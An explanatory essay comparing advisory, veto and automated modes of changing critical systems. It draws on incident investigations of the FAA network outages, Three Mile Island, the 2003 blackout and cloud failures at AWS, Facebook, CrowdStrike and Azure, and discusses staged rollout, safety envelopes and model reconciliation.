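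The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* describes an analysis by Cisco, which made the older routers. Cisco said that L3Harris had put Juniper devices at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on that is better suited to the centre, and that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it and did not need the feature for this job. Jalopnik reports that the feature was on by default, so L3Harris may simply have left it on.

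Most of these explanations are compatible. A faulty line could have made the connection unstable, an unnecessary feature could have multiplied the messages, and older routers could have been unable to process them. The disagreement is largely about which company should have prevented the combination, and each has a commercial reason to blame another.

All the findings are preliminary. Bedford presented his on 1 December while the FAA was still evaluating them. The next day, Duffy asked the transportation department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy said L3Harris had withheld its logs from the day, but the company said FAA officials had begun reading them on 14 November.

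### Would another mode have prevented it?

Nobody has tested the same installation in another mode, so we can only infer how advice or automation would have changed the outcome. A program that advised the technician would have helped if it had tested the fibre line or treated the failure in October as a reason to stop. If it had relied on the planners' belief that the site was harmless, it would probably have recommended the same daytime job. An automated installer could have been programmed not to activate a device that had not finished configuring itself, whereas the technician went ahead. Without such a rule, it could have repeated the mistake at many sites before anyone noticed the flood.

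The FAA's role in the change was close to veto mode. CNN describes a March 2025 FAA memo under which contractors send notifications of maintenance instead of requests, and the work goes ahead without the agency's approval. An FAA liaison still evaluates each notification, but CNN's sources said a handful of liaisons handle thousands of them. The FAA denies that the memo reduced oversight. L3Harris gave notice of the El Dorado work on 9 November, four days in advance. Bedford said an FAA technician monitored the work, but the agency later said such escorts only provide access to the building.

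A required signature might not have stopped the change, because an approver who shared Duffy and Bedford's understanding of the network would have had no reason to refuse. It might still have reduced the harm. A local technician could have moved the work to the night, and an approver who knew about the failed attempt could have asked what caused it.

### An earlier failure on the same network

The network had failed in a similar way in 2009, when L3Harris's predecessor, Harris, ran it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2010) traced that outage to a temporary router in Los Angeles, which Harris had set up on 21 October with an error in its list of permitted routes. Authorised routes kept the traffic flowing correctly, so the error had no effect at first. On 19 November an engineer replaced the router, copied the faulty list to the new router and reconnected the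 link to Salt Lake City. The network then sent all its traffic through Los Angeles to Salt Lake City, over a link that was too small. The change affected 129 facilities instead of the expected 21, and 820 flights were late.

Harris took five hours to find the problem, partly because engineers were mistaken about the network's health. An automatic tool should have raised an alarm whenever a router's processor ran above 60% of capacity for ten minutes. Somebody had set a filter to silence recurring alarms from one router, but a mistake in the filter silenced the alarms from every router. Engineers spot-checked other core routers, which looked normal, but they did not check Salt Lake City, where the overload was.

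After the outage, Harris repaired the alarm tool and planned to have staff actively watch the network during any work on core routers. WSB Radio reports Bedford's view that the procedures adopted after 2009 have not been effective. One possible reason is that the El Dorado device was at the edge of the network. A rule that covers only core routers contains the same structure error as the 2026 schedule, because it is based on the assumption that trouble starts in the core. This is also an inference, since the public accounts do not include the monitoring rules that applied in 2026.

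### Cooling water at Three Mile Island

An override did serious harm in the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny published the official account that October. The accident began when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped and pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

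The operators believed the valve had closed, because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a command to open, not the valve's actual position. The pipe below the valve was hot, which should have been a clue, but the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had already been leaking slightly.

They also made a structure error. Within minutes, emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, and took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they sharply cut the emergency flow. But when there is a leak at the top of the tank, its level can rise while the reactor is losing water. The core overheated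 and partly melted.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Automated mode without an override would have been safer in this case. But locking operators out of every emergency system would also prevent them from stopping a pump that had started on a false reading.

An advisory program's usefulness would have depended on its inputs, though this is again a judgement and not a finding of the commission. A program that read only the valve light and the pressuriser level would probably have recommended the same mistake the operators made. One that compared the water's temperature with its pressure could have detected that the water was close to boiling and recommended more cooling.

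Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had already made the same error in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers recognised the danger, but their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canada task force investigated it and published its final report in 2004. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The dispatchers did not know it had failed, so they took the lack of new alarms to mean that the grid had no new problems.

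Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about signs of trouble, but the dispatchers saw no matching alarms and were slow to believe them. Shortly after 4:05 p.m., the loss of another overloaded line started a cascade that the dispatchers could no longer stop. The task force also found a longer-standing structure error: the company did not understand how easily the voltage in the Cleveland and Akron area could become unstable.

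The regional coordinator already had advisory software that estimated the state of the grid and calculated what would happen if any line failed, but it gave no usable results for most of the afternoon. The software had the wrong status for one line, and the engineer who corrected this forgot to switch the software's automatic runs back on.

Automated mode might have done better. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 4:05 could have prevented the cascade. Equipment that measures voltage at the substations and disconnects customers when the voltage falls too low would not have depended on FirstEnergy's alarm software. But it might not have acted early enough, because the engineers who chose its settings might have had the same mistaken view of the area's voltage.

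### Missing speed limits in Wales

In the third case, the system was already mostly automated, and nobody was hurt. The Cambrian line in Wales sends speed limits by radio to a display in each driver's cab. On 20 October 2017, a driver reported a fault in the information on his display. Signalling staff then found that several trains were not receiving any temporary speed restrictions. One train had approached a level crossing at about 80 kilometres an hour, where a temporary limit of 30 was in force to give people using the crossing enough warning.

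The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2019 that a signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and had not reloaded the restrictions. The signallers believed the trains were receiving them because a screen in the control centre showed the restrictions as loaded. This state error resulted from a structure error in the design. The supplier had relied on signallers to check the restrictions on that screen, wrongly treating it as independent evidence of what the trains received.

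The investigators' account suggests that neither advisory nor automated mode would have helped without a reading from the trains. A signaller asked to approve the result of the restart would have looked at the screen and approved it. Fully automated control had lost the data in the first place.

### What an override can add

The Cambrian driver noticed a problem that the signallers' screen did not show, presumably because he expected a restriction and his display had none. An override reduces harm in the same way, when the operator has correct information that the machine lacks, such as an unusual noise from a pump. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such information. They overrode the automatic cooling because a light misled them and they misunderstood a gauge.

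An operator's approval adds little when the display and the machine's recommendation use the same wrong data. Suppose one restart in 1,000 loses the speed restrictions, and the screen shows them as loaded either way. After a signaller has checked the screen, the chance that the restrictions are missing is still 1 in 1,000. This is an extreme case of two checks that miss the same errors. Suppose the signaller instead checks which restrictions a train has received, and this detects 95% of losses. If the check finds no loss, the chance that the restrictions are missing falls to about 1 in 20,000.

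An operator can also discount true information. FirstEnergy's dispatchers received telephone calls that contradicted their screens but trusted the screens for a long time. Telling operators which displays depend on the same computer can reduce this risk, so that they do not count three agreeing screens as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Reading the actual state

The simplest remedy for a state error is to measure the relevant condition immediately before acting, rather than rely on a record or the last command. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required plants to show the relief valve's actual position. At El Dorado, the corresponding step would have been to test the fibre line before connecting anything to it.

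Operators need a way to tell whether a silent alarm system is still working. Software can send a harmless test alarm every five minutes, and a separate device can warn the operators if it does not appear. With this test, FirstEnergy's dispatchers could have learned of the failure by about 2:19 p.m., about 45 minutes before the first of the three lines disconnected. Test alarms from different routers would also have exposed the faulty filter on the FAA's network in 2009.

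Operators also need to check the system's state after the change. A former FAA technician told CNN that before leaving a site he always phoned the air traffic controllers to ask whether their equipment was working. It is unclear whether the L3Harris technician did so. A call might have come too early to reveal the flood, so it is better to stay on site, or to keep someone available who can reverse the change, until the measurements have been normal for some time.

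Measurements can be wrong too. An extra sensor helps most when it works by a different principle or sends its reading over a different path, since two identical sensors may fail for the same reason. More readings also crowd the display, as on the flight-computer page where pilots missed errors, so a designer has to choose the few readings that would change the decision.

### Showing consequences and rehearsing the change

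A prediction of what the change will do can expose a wrong model if the operator finds the prediction implausible before the change, or if measurements differ from it afterwards. The prediction has to be specific. "Limited to no impact" is hard to compare with measurements, whereas "no neighbouring router will receive more than 50 connection attempts a minute" would have been false within seconds of the flood at El Dorado.

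However, a prediction can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. In 2003, the regional coordinator's program could not predict the effect of losing one line while it had the wrong status for another. A useful display therefore lists the main assumptions beside the result, such as which lines the program treats as in service, and shows when it last received a reading from each.

Engineers can also try the change on a copy of the system, either a simulation or a laboratory with the same equipment. A dry run can reveal structure errors that no measurement of the live system would show, because engineers can break the copy on purpose. It might have revealed that a device at the edge of the FAA's network could flood the centre, but only if the copy had included the older routers, the broadcasting feature, the copper backup and a faulty fibre line. L3Harris says it had tested its equipment for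 years. Federal officials nonetheless pressed the company on whether it had fully vetted this particular setup, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Engineers cannot rehearse every combination of faults. A site with 20 components has 20 possible single failures, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers can usually test all the single failures and many of the pairs, and then choose larger groups by asking which faults would make each other worse. A test copy of the site also reproduces its builders' mistakes about the real one. If they wrongly believe that two networks are separate, they may build them that way in the copy, and the dry run will appear to confirm the error.

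### Stopping after an unexplained failure

An unexpected failure is evidence that somebody's model is wrong. Suppose that before a job there is a 5% chance that the engineers have misunderstood something important about the site. If they have understood it correctly, the installation fails 2% of the time, for trivial reasons. If they have not, it fails half the time. After one unexplained failure, the chance that their model is wrong is

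$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.57.$$

A second failure raises the probability of a misunderstanding to 97%, if each attempt is an independent test. The numbers are illustrative, but even a rare misunderstanding becomes the most likely explanation after the work has failed twice for no known reason.

At El Dorado, the technician stopped after the first failure, but nobody found the fault in the fibre line in the more than three weeks before the second attempt. A suspension is useful only if somebody uses it to look for the cause. An organisation could forbid another attempt until an engineer has explained the failure, and could have the software block activation of the equipment until then. This would also take the decision away from a technician who has travelled to a remote site and wants to finish the job.

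The rule can cause needless delay, because many failures have trivial causes, such as a loose cable. The delay could be dangerous if the old equipment were about to fail. An organisation could allow retries without an explanation only where it can reverse the change at once and a failure would affect a small part of the system. On the FAA's network, though, the planners believed that a failure at El Dorado would have a small effect, so they might have exempted it.

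### Model reconciliation

Most of these remedies help an operator compare a model with the real system. *Model reconciliation* addresses differences between the operator's model and the machine's. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues introduced it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They argued that people often find a machine's plan puzzling because their model differs from the machine's. An explanation based only on the machine's model may leave them puzzled, so it should identify the differences that matter.

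In their formulation, the machine has a plan $\pi$ that is the best available according to its own model. According to the person's model, $M_H$, some other plan looks better. An explanation is a set of corrections, $E$, to the person's model. It is *complete* if $\pi$ is the cheapest plan once the person has accepted the corrections:

$$\text{cost}(\pi, M_H + E) = \min_{\pi'} \text{cost}(\pi', M_H + E).$$

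A program searches for the smallest complete set of corrections, so the person does not have to read a list of every difference.

For example, suppose that a dispatcher has to disconnect line 4 so that a crew can work on it. Its load will move to line 5. The short plan is simply to open the breaker on line 4. The long plan is to close a link to a neighbouring substation first, which takes half of the load off line 5. The software recommends the long plan, but the dispatcher thinks the extra step is unnecessary. Their models differ in three ways:

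- The dispatcher thinks line 5 can carry 140 megawatts. The software has a limit of 80, because of damage found that morning.
- The dispatcher does not know that a local generator is running, which takes 30 megawatts off line 5.
- The dispatcher does not know that a factory has reopened, which adds 30 megawatts.

The table shows how the short plan looks to the dispatcher after different explanations.

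| What the software has explained | Expected load on line 5 (MW) | Believed limit (MW) | Does the short plan look safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 140 | Yes |
| Limit | 100 | 80 | No |
| Limit and generator | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Limit and factory | 130 | 80 | No |
| Limit, generator and factory | 100 | 80 | No |

The smallest complete explanation is the new limit alone. But if the dispatcher later hears about the generator, the short plan will look safe again, and the dispatcher may wrongly conclude that the software made a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a *monotonic* explanation, which no further correction can undo. Here the smallest one is the limit and the factory. It takes slightly longer to read, but it is safer if the dispatcher will probably hear more news during the shift.

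The method assumes that the machine's model of the system is correct and that its estimate of the person's beliefs is accurate. Both assumptions are doubtful in a control room. The software might estimate the dispatcher's model from the displays they have opened and the notices they have acknowledged, but a dispatcher can acknowledge a notice without reading it. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati later relaxed the second assumption by looking for explanations that work for several possible versions of the person's model.

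Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea with people in a 2019 study. Participants played members of a simulated search-and-rescue team, in which a robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map and a commander outside had an old one. Some participants wrote explanations for the robot's route, and others used the commander's map and explanations to judge routes. The results broadly supported the method, because people could usually recognise a route as the best one when the explanation covered the relevant differences between the maps. But the participants were not trained operators, and a map with a few blocked corridors is much simpler than a power grid. The robot's map was also always right, so the study does not show whether explanations help people reject a bad plan.

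A short explanation could also help when the software's model is wrong, because it gives the operator a specific claim to check. In the example, the dispatcher might know that a crew repaired line 5 at noon and that its limit is 140 megawatts again. An unexplained recommendation to close the link would not show that the software's limit was out of date. If the explanation includes the limit of 80 megawatts, the dispatcher can correct it, and the software can then recommend the short plan. But a dispatcher who had not heard from the crew might accept the outdated limit more readily because it came with a reason. A fair test would therefore include cases in which the software's model is wrong, and count how often operators notice the error with and without explanations.

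## How does automated execution go wrong, and what limits the damage?

Like an operator, a program that changes a system relies on assumptions about that system. If an assumption is false, a program in automated mode can make a harmful change at thousands of sites before anyone has looked at the change. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, commits to publishing a summary of a failure only when the failure has broad and significant effects on customers, so many smaller failures may go unreported.

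### An empty address at AWS

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's automation made its DynamoDB database unreachable. Many other AWS services in Northern Virginia depend on DynamoDB, and the outage also disrupted services outside Amazon. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into a list of numeric addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them frequently as equipment fails or new capacity arrives. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that manage these records. The Planner monitors the equipment and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the addresses for each name. The Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in different places, so that the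 others can continue if one fails.

The outage happened in five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
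4. The faster Enactor had finished and was running a clean-up, which deletes plans that are many versions old. It deleted the old plan that had just come into force.
5. The name now had no addresses. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan.

The mistake was to assume that a plan that was newer at the start would still be newer when the Enactor applied it. This was nearly always true, because an Enactor normally finishes quickly. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, every system that tried to open a new connection through the main name began to fail, without the damage having to spread from machine to machine.

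Engineers had to repair the records by hand. They traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m., restored some of their internal tools by 1:15, and restored all the records by 2:25. But the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours because other automated systems had fallen behind.

One of these systems manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share a server). It holds a lease on each server, a temporary registration that it has to renew every few minutes through DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted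 some of the system's computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual machines then started without working network connections, because the system that sends out network settings also had a backlog. As a result, health checks, the automatic tests that take faulty equipment out of service, repeatedly removed working equipment and returned it when the next test succeeded. The extra load slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Some callers to businesses using Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the working equipment came back into service.

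### A command at Facebook

The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021 began with a command issued during routine maintenance. According to Facebook (2021), the command was meant to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres, but it disconnected the whole backbone instead. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it but had a bug. Communications of the ACM reports that the command, the audit tool and the bug remain uncertain, and that Facebook declined to add to its account.

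An automatic rule then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller sites contain DNS servers, which announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. A server withdraws its announcement if it cannot reach the data centres. The rule is designed for cases where one site has a bad connection and healthy sites can take over. With the backbone gone, every site lost contact with the data centres and withdrew its announcements, so nobody could find Facebook's DNS servers even though they were still running. Facebook gives no exact timing, but writes that it all happened "very fast".

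Recovery was slow because the engineers' access depended on the systems that had failed. Their normal connection and separate emergency connection were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed them further. Richard (2022), a reliability manager at the company, said in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

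Engineers also had to restore the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook says its "storm" drills, which take a data centre or a whole region offline, helped prepare staff for this stage, although it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

### An update from CrowdStrike

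CrowdStrike, a security company, supplies a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a small file listing new behaviour for the Windows version to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this kind of file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The file's automatic validator was also built for 21. Earlier tests and files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

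CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, starting with its own staff, but it did not stage the release of these files, which were meant to respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied on the earlier tests, the validator and the success of previous files. The four previous files of this type gave little assurance, since none had used the faulty part.

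By the time CrowdStrike withdrew the file, after 78 minutes, more than 8 million Windows systems had entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded a correction, because CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online by 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal. If 8 million computers each needed ten minutes of a technician's time, repairs would take about 1.3 million hours.

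### What staged rollout can detect

A staged rollout would probably have confined CrowdStrike's error to a small share of its customers' computers, because the crash followed soon after the file arrived. In a staged rollout, one group of machines, often called the canary, receives the change first. For a set period, called the bake time, software compares the group's crashes, errors and delays with their usual levels. It then either extends the change to a larger group or stops it, and may restore the old version. CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for its files after the outage.

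The canary group has to be large enough to include the conditions that cause trouble. If a fault appears on a share $p$ of machines, a group of $n$ randomly chosen machines will reveal it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A railway with 20 signalling centres cannot run a trial of either size.

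The bake time also has to be long enough for delayed faults to appear. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications from more than 200 sites, was already using staged rollouts with health checks when it failed on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a faulty configuration passed every check because it caused crashes only later, during a clean-up that ran separately. By then the configuration had reached every site, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version, the copy it would use for a rollback. Reloading the configurations on a crashed server took about 4.5 hours, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours.

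Microsoft has since made each server finish processing a configuration before it reports success, which should reveal such a fault within ten seconds. It also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45, which delays new rules for customers who are trying to block an attack.

Some faults appear only at full scale, however long the bake time. Suppose AWS's server manager could re-establish 1,000 leases a minute and each lease lasted five minutes. It could then keep at most 5,000 leases current. A trial with 4,000 servers would succeed without revealing that some leases would lapse with 6,000. The actual numbers are not public. AWS is adding tests of this recovery process to its existing scale tests.

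### How well does an automatic stop work?

The most detailed published measurements of automatic stopping come from Gandalf, a Microsoft program that decides whether a rollout on its Azure cloud should continue. More than 300 rollouts took place on Azure every day when Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, described it. The difficulty is to work out which of them, if any, caused a rise in faults. Gandalf first looks for fault counts far above a forecast based on the previous 30 days. It then scores each recent update by

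$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the number of faults that followed the update within period $i$, and $B$ is the number in the three days before the update. The four periods are an hour, a day, three days and the whole time since the update, and the weight $w_i$ is greatest for the shortest. If 4 faults preceded an update and 40 followed it within one of these periods, the logarithm for that period is about 2. If 38 preceded it instead, the logarithm is about −2.6, because the trouble had mostly started before the update.

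Gandalf also checks that nearly all the machines with the fault had received the suspected update. A classifier trained on past cases then determines whether the effects are serious enough to stop the rollout. A quick analysis takes about five minutes and covers the hour before and after each update. A slower one takes about three hours and covers 30 days, to catch faults that emerge late. Li and colleagues describe a fault that appeared more than 32 hours after the update.

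The published results cover eight months of 2018. Precision is the share of Gandalf's stops that were correct, and recall is its catch rate.

| | Software on the host machines | Services that manage the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 19 components | 4 components, over 1,200 regional deployments |
| Outcome | 155 critical failures caught early | 39 stops, of which 2 were false alarms; 2 bad deployments missed |
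| Reported precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Reported recall | 100% | 99.8% |

These are strong results, but the recall figures look better than they are. The 100% means no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller failures that Gandalf missed would not count. For the management services, Gandalf had 37 correct stops and 2 misses, so it caught 95% of bad deployments if each stop concerned one deployment. The reported 99.8% is close to the share of all 1,200 deployments that were not misses. On the same assumption, the false rejection rate was only about 0.2%.

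Gandalf missed two bad deployments, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component reported only general time-outs. It can also attribute a failure to the wrong change. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. A customer's later update failed when it tried to use the folder, so Gandalf identified the later update as the cause.

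Gandalf's automatic decisions also replaced much of the human approval process. Release managers used to exchange emails with several teams to clear suspicious alerts. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf cut the time for a full deployment by more than half, but they don't separate the effect of removing approvals from that of better fault detection.

### What rollback can restore

A rollback works only if the earlier version is intact, still suits the rest of the system, and can be loaded by the affected machines. The first condition failed at Azure Front Door, which had overwritten its good copy, and the third failed in the CrowdStrike case because customers' computers kept crashing. Engineers can reduce the risk of losing a good version by keeping several versions and waiting hours or days before marking the latest one as good. Microsoft has made it easier to return Front Door to any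 previous saved version.

Restoring a file does not reverse what happened while the change was in force. On a power grid, a dispatcher can return a switch to its old position but cannot undo the ageing of a transformer that overheated in the meantime. Limits on physical changes therefore have to prevent the dangerous state from occurring. Even a reversible change may need a gradual return, as Facebook's did.

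### Rate limits and safety envelopes

A rate limit restricts how much of a system can change in a given time. AWS is adding one to cap the capacity that a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can remove after failed health checks. If the limit were 20%, the load balancer would remove only a fifth of the servers when a faulty health check reported that all of them had failed. But if half the servers really had failed, the same limit would leave many of them in service. Rate limits also don't stop small changes with large effects. One empty record disabled DynamoDB, and a limit of 100 record changes a minute would have allowed that change.

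A safety envelope can forbid a dangerous result regardless of its size. For example, a rule that every important name must always have at least one address might have kept DynamoDB reachable. AWS says it will add protections against incorrect plans before it switches the Planner and Enactors back on, but does not specify them.

An envelope helps only if it is sound and does not share the main program's error. Facebook's audit tool was separate from the command it should have blocked, but a bug in the tool let the command through. CrowdStrike's validator used the same wrong number of inputs as the definition it checked against. CrowdStrike has since added a check to the program on customers' computers that compares the number of inputs supplied with the number the file expects. A program that cannot read past the end of its list will not crash in this way, even if the validator is wrong.

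Microsoft's new safeguard for Front Door also tests the real effect of a change. On each server, an isolated process called the Food Taster loads a new configuration before the processes that handle customer traffic do. If the Food Taster crashes, the server keeps its old configuration. Tiwari and colleagues expected it to be in use worldwide in January 2026. The Food Taster should catch a configuration that crashes on loading, but not one that loads correctly and sends traffic to the wrong place. An industrial plant has no equivalent for many physical changes. For example, it cannot test a higher temperature on a spare reactor first.

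As in the cooling trials, engineers can hardly list every limit in advance. The limits for a pump might cover its speed and pressure but not how often it starts and stops, so a controller could wear the pump out while staying within all of them. If the limits are too tight, people may get used to bypassing them.

### A way back in

Recovery access is a way to inspect and restore a system without using the part that has failed. It can be a separate network with its own power, a local control panel, or a person with a key. Facebook had a separate connection, but the outage disabled it too. Engineers can find hidden dependencies by disconnecting the main system during a drill and trying to log in.

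Equipment should also be able to start without instructions from a distant controller. Between 30 September and 1 October 2026, some upgraded Azure network gateways could not retrieve the configuration they needed from a central service, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. A local copy of the configuration can help in such cases. Front Door's servers now keep one, which has cut their restart time from about 4.5 hours to about an hour.

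Emergency access makes a system easier to attack, because intruders may use it too. Facebook accepted slower recovery in exchange for better everyday security. Operators in a gas network's control room might choose differently, since hours without control could endanger people. Emergency access also does little when many machines fail at once. It would get an engineer into one of the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled, but not into 8 million of them quickly.

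### Acting before a machine fails

Automated changes can prevent outages as well as cause them. Narya, another Microsoft program, predicts which physical servers in Azure will soon fail and acts before they do. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao et al., 2020) describes what happened in one case without such action. A model had given a server a 70% chance of failing, but nobody moved its virtual machines. The server crashed 31 hours later, and 17 virtual machines went offline for more than an hour.

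Acting on every prediction would do harm too, because some are wrong and moving a virtual machine can interrupt a customer. Microsoft originally used one fixed plan for all predicted failures, which included moving the virtual machines, waiting a week and then forcing off any that remained. Narya instead tries different actions on similar servers, such as restarting the server, moving its customers or doing nothing. It counts the interruptions that follow each action and gradually uses those with the fewest more often. It keeps trying the others because the best action can change. For instance, a low processor speed may be a sign of failure until a software update starts lowering the speed to save energy.

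Narya had run for 15 months when Levy and colleagues reported nine experiments on live servers. On average, it reduced customer interruptions by 26% compared with the fixed plan, while a perfect choice of action would have reduced them by 35%. Interruptions are a more useful measure than prediction accuracy, because a correct prediction can still be followed by a bad action. Since the fixed plan was also automatic, the experiments do not show how Narya compares with engineers choosing each action themselves.

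Narya's successor has operated since 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, credit it with a further reduction of over 36% in reboots. Their announcement does not give the period or explain the comparison, so the figure is weaker evidence than Narya's experiments. The new system also arranges the repair of the failing server. If it cannot move a virtual machine, it asks the customer to do so by a deadline.

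These methods suit a cloud with spare servers and many similar failures to learn from. A grid operator could not experiment this way on an overheating transformer, because a wrong response could destroy it.

### What people still do

In these designs, people set rules for changes instead of approving each one. They decide how much of the system may change at once, how long a rollout must wait, and which results no program may produce. At Microsoft, for example, developers can configure Gandalf to ignore server restarts during an update that requires them. To make such choices, people need knowledge of the system that fault counts alone do not provide.

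People also decide what happens to changes that the software has stopped, and they sometimes let bad ones through. When Gandalf halted an update to one Azure service, the team responsible thought the update was unrelated to the faults, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Gandalf halted the update again at the next stage, and the team then confirmed that it was the cause. A similar decision did more damage at Azure Front Door on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the global outage. The protection system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed it during a manual clean-up, and availability suffered across about 6% of Europe and 16% of Africa.

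Microsoft now requires clean-up work on Front Door to go through the same stages and checks as any other change. Halted changes in general should follow the same rule, restarting with a small group even if an engineer concludes that the stop was a false alarm. In an emergency, engineers may need to act faster, as AWS's engineers did when they switched off the failover that was removing healthy equipment. An organisation can allow for this by letting engineers stop automation immediately but requiring the usual checks before they resume a halted change.

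Newer systems that use language models to manage computer services mostly leave changes to people. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 of these systems in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* and found that only two had authority to make changes, both within restricted sets of actions.

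## What if there is too little time for a person to decide?

A person can approve or reject a change only if there is time to do so before the harm occurs. Suppose that evidence of trouble appears on a screen, and that without action the harm follows after a time $T$. Advisory mode can prevent the harm only if

$$T > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

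The last term includes the time the change needs to take effect, such as the 20 seconds a pump takes to reach full speed. A good recommendation shortens the middle two terms, but the operator still has to notice and read it.

There has to be enough time for slow responses as well as average ones. A dispatcher who usually needs a minute to decide may still miss a two-minute deadline one time in ten. Decisions also queue. A dispatcher who faces five alarms and needs a minute for each will not start on the fifth for four minutes.

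Planned changes, such as replacing a router, can usually wait, so there is nearly always enough time for a person to decide. The time available for operational changes varies much more. In 2003, FirstEnergy's dispatchers had about an hour between the loss of their first transmission line and the start of the cascade, which would have been enough time if they had known what was happening. A short circuit allows only a fraction of a second to respond.

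An operator can also make some urgent decisions in advance. For example, a dispatcher can approve a plan in the morning for software to cut one power station's output if a particular line fails. If the line fails later that day, the software acts within seconds, but a person has already considered that specific case.

### Protection that acts alone

Protective relays act without approval because a short circuit can damage equipment, or push nearby generators out of step with the grid, before anyone could read an alarm. A relay also performs only a narrow check, such as whether the current exceeds a limit that engineers set beforehand. If a relay disconnects a healthy line by mistake, the grid can usually keep running, because operators run it to withstand the loss of any one line.

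Reactor shutdown systems work similarly. When a reading such as reactor power or coolant pressure crosses a limit, the system inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A needless shutdown costs the operator electricity sales but usually leaves the reactor in a safer state.

Nuclear regulators apply the same reasoning to events that develop over minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements (2016) call for automatic safety actions, so that no operator action is necessary within "a justified period of time" from the start of an accident. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically in fast-acting faults, which it describes as typically those of less than 30 minutes. Some older American reactors are designed for only 10 minutes without operator action.

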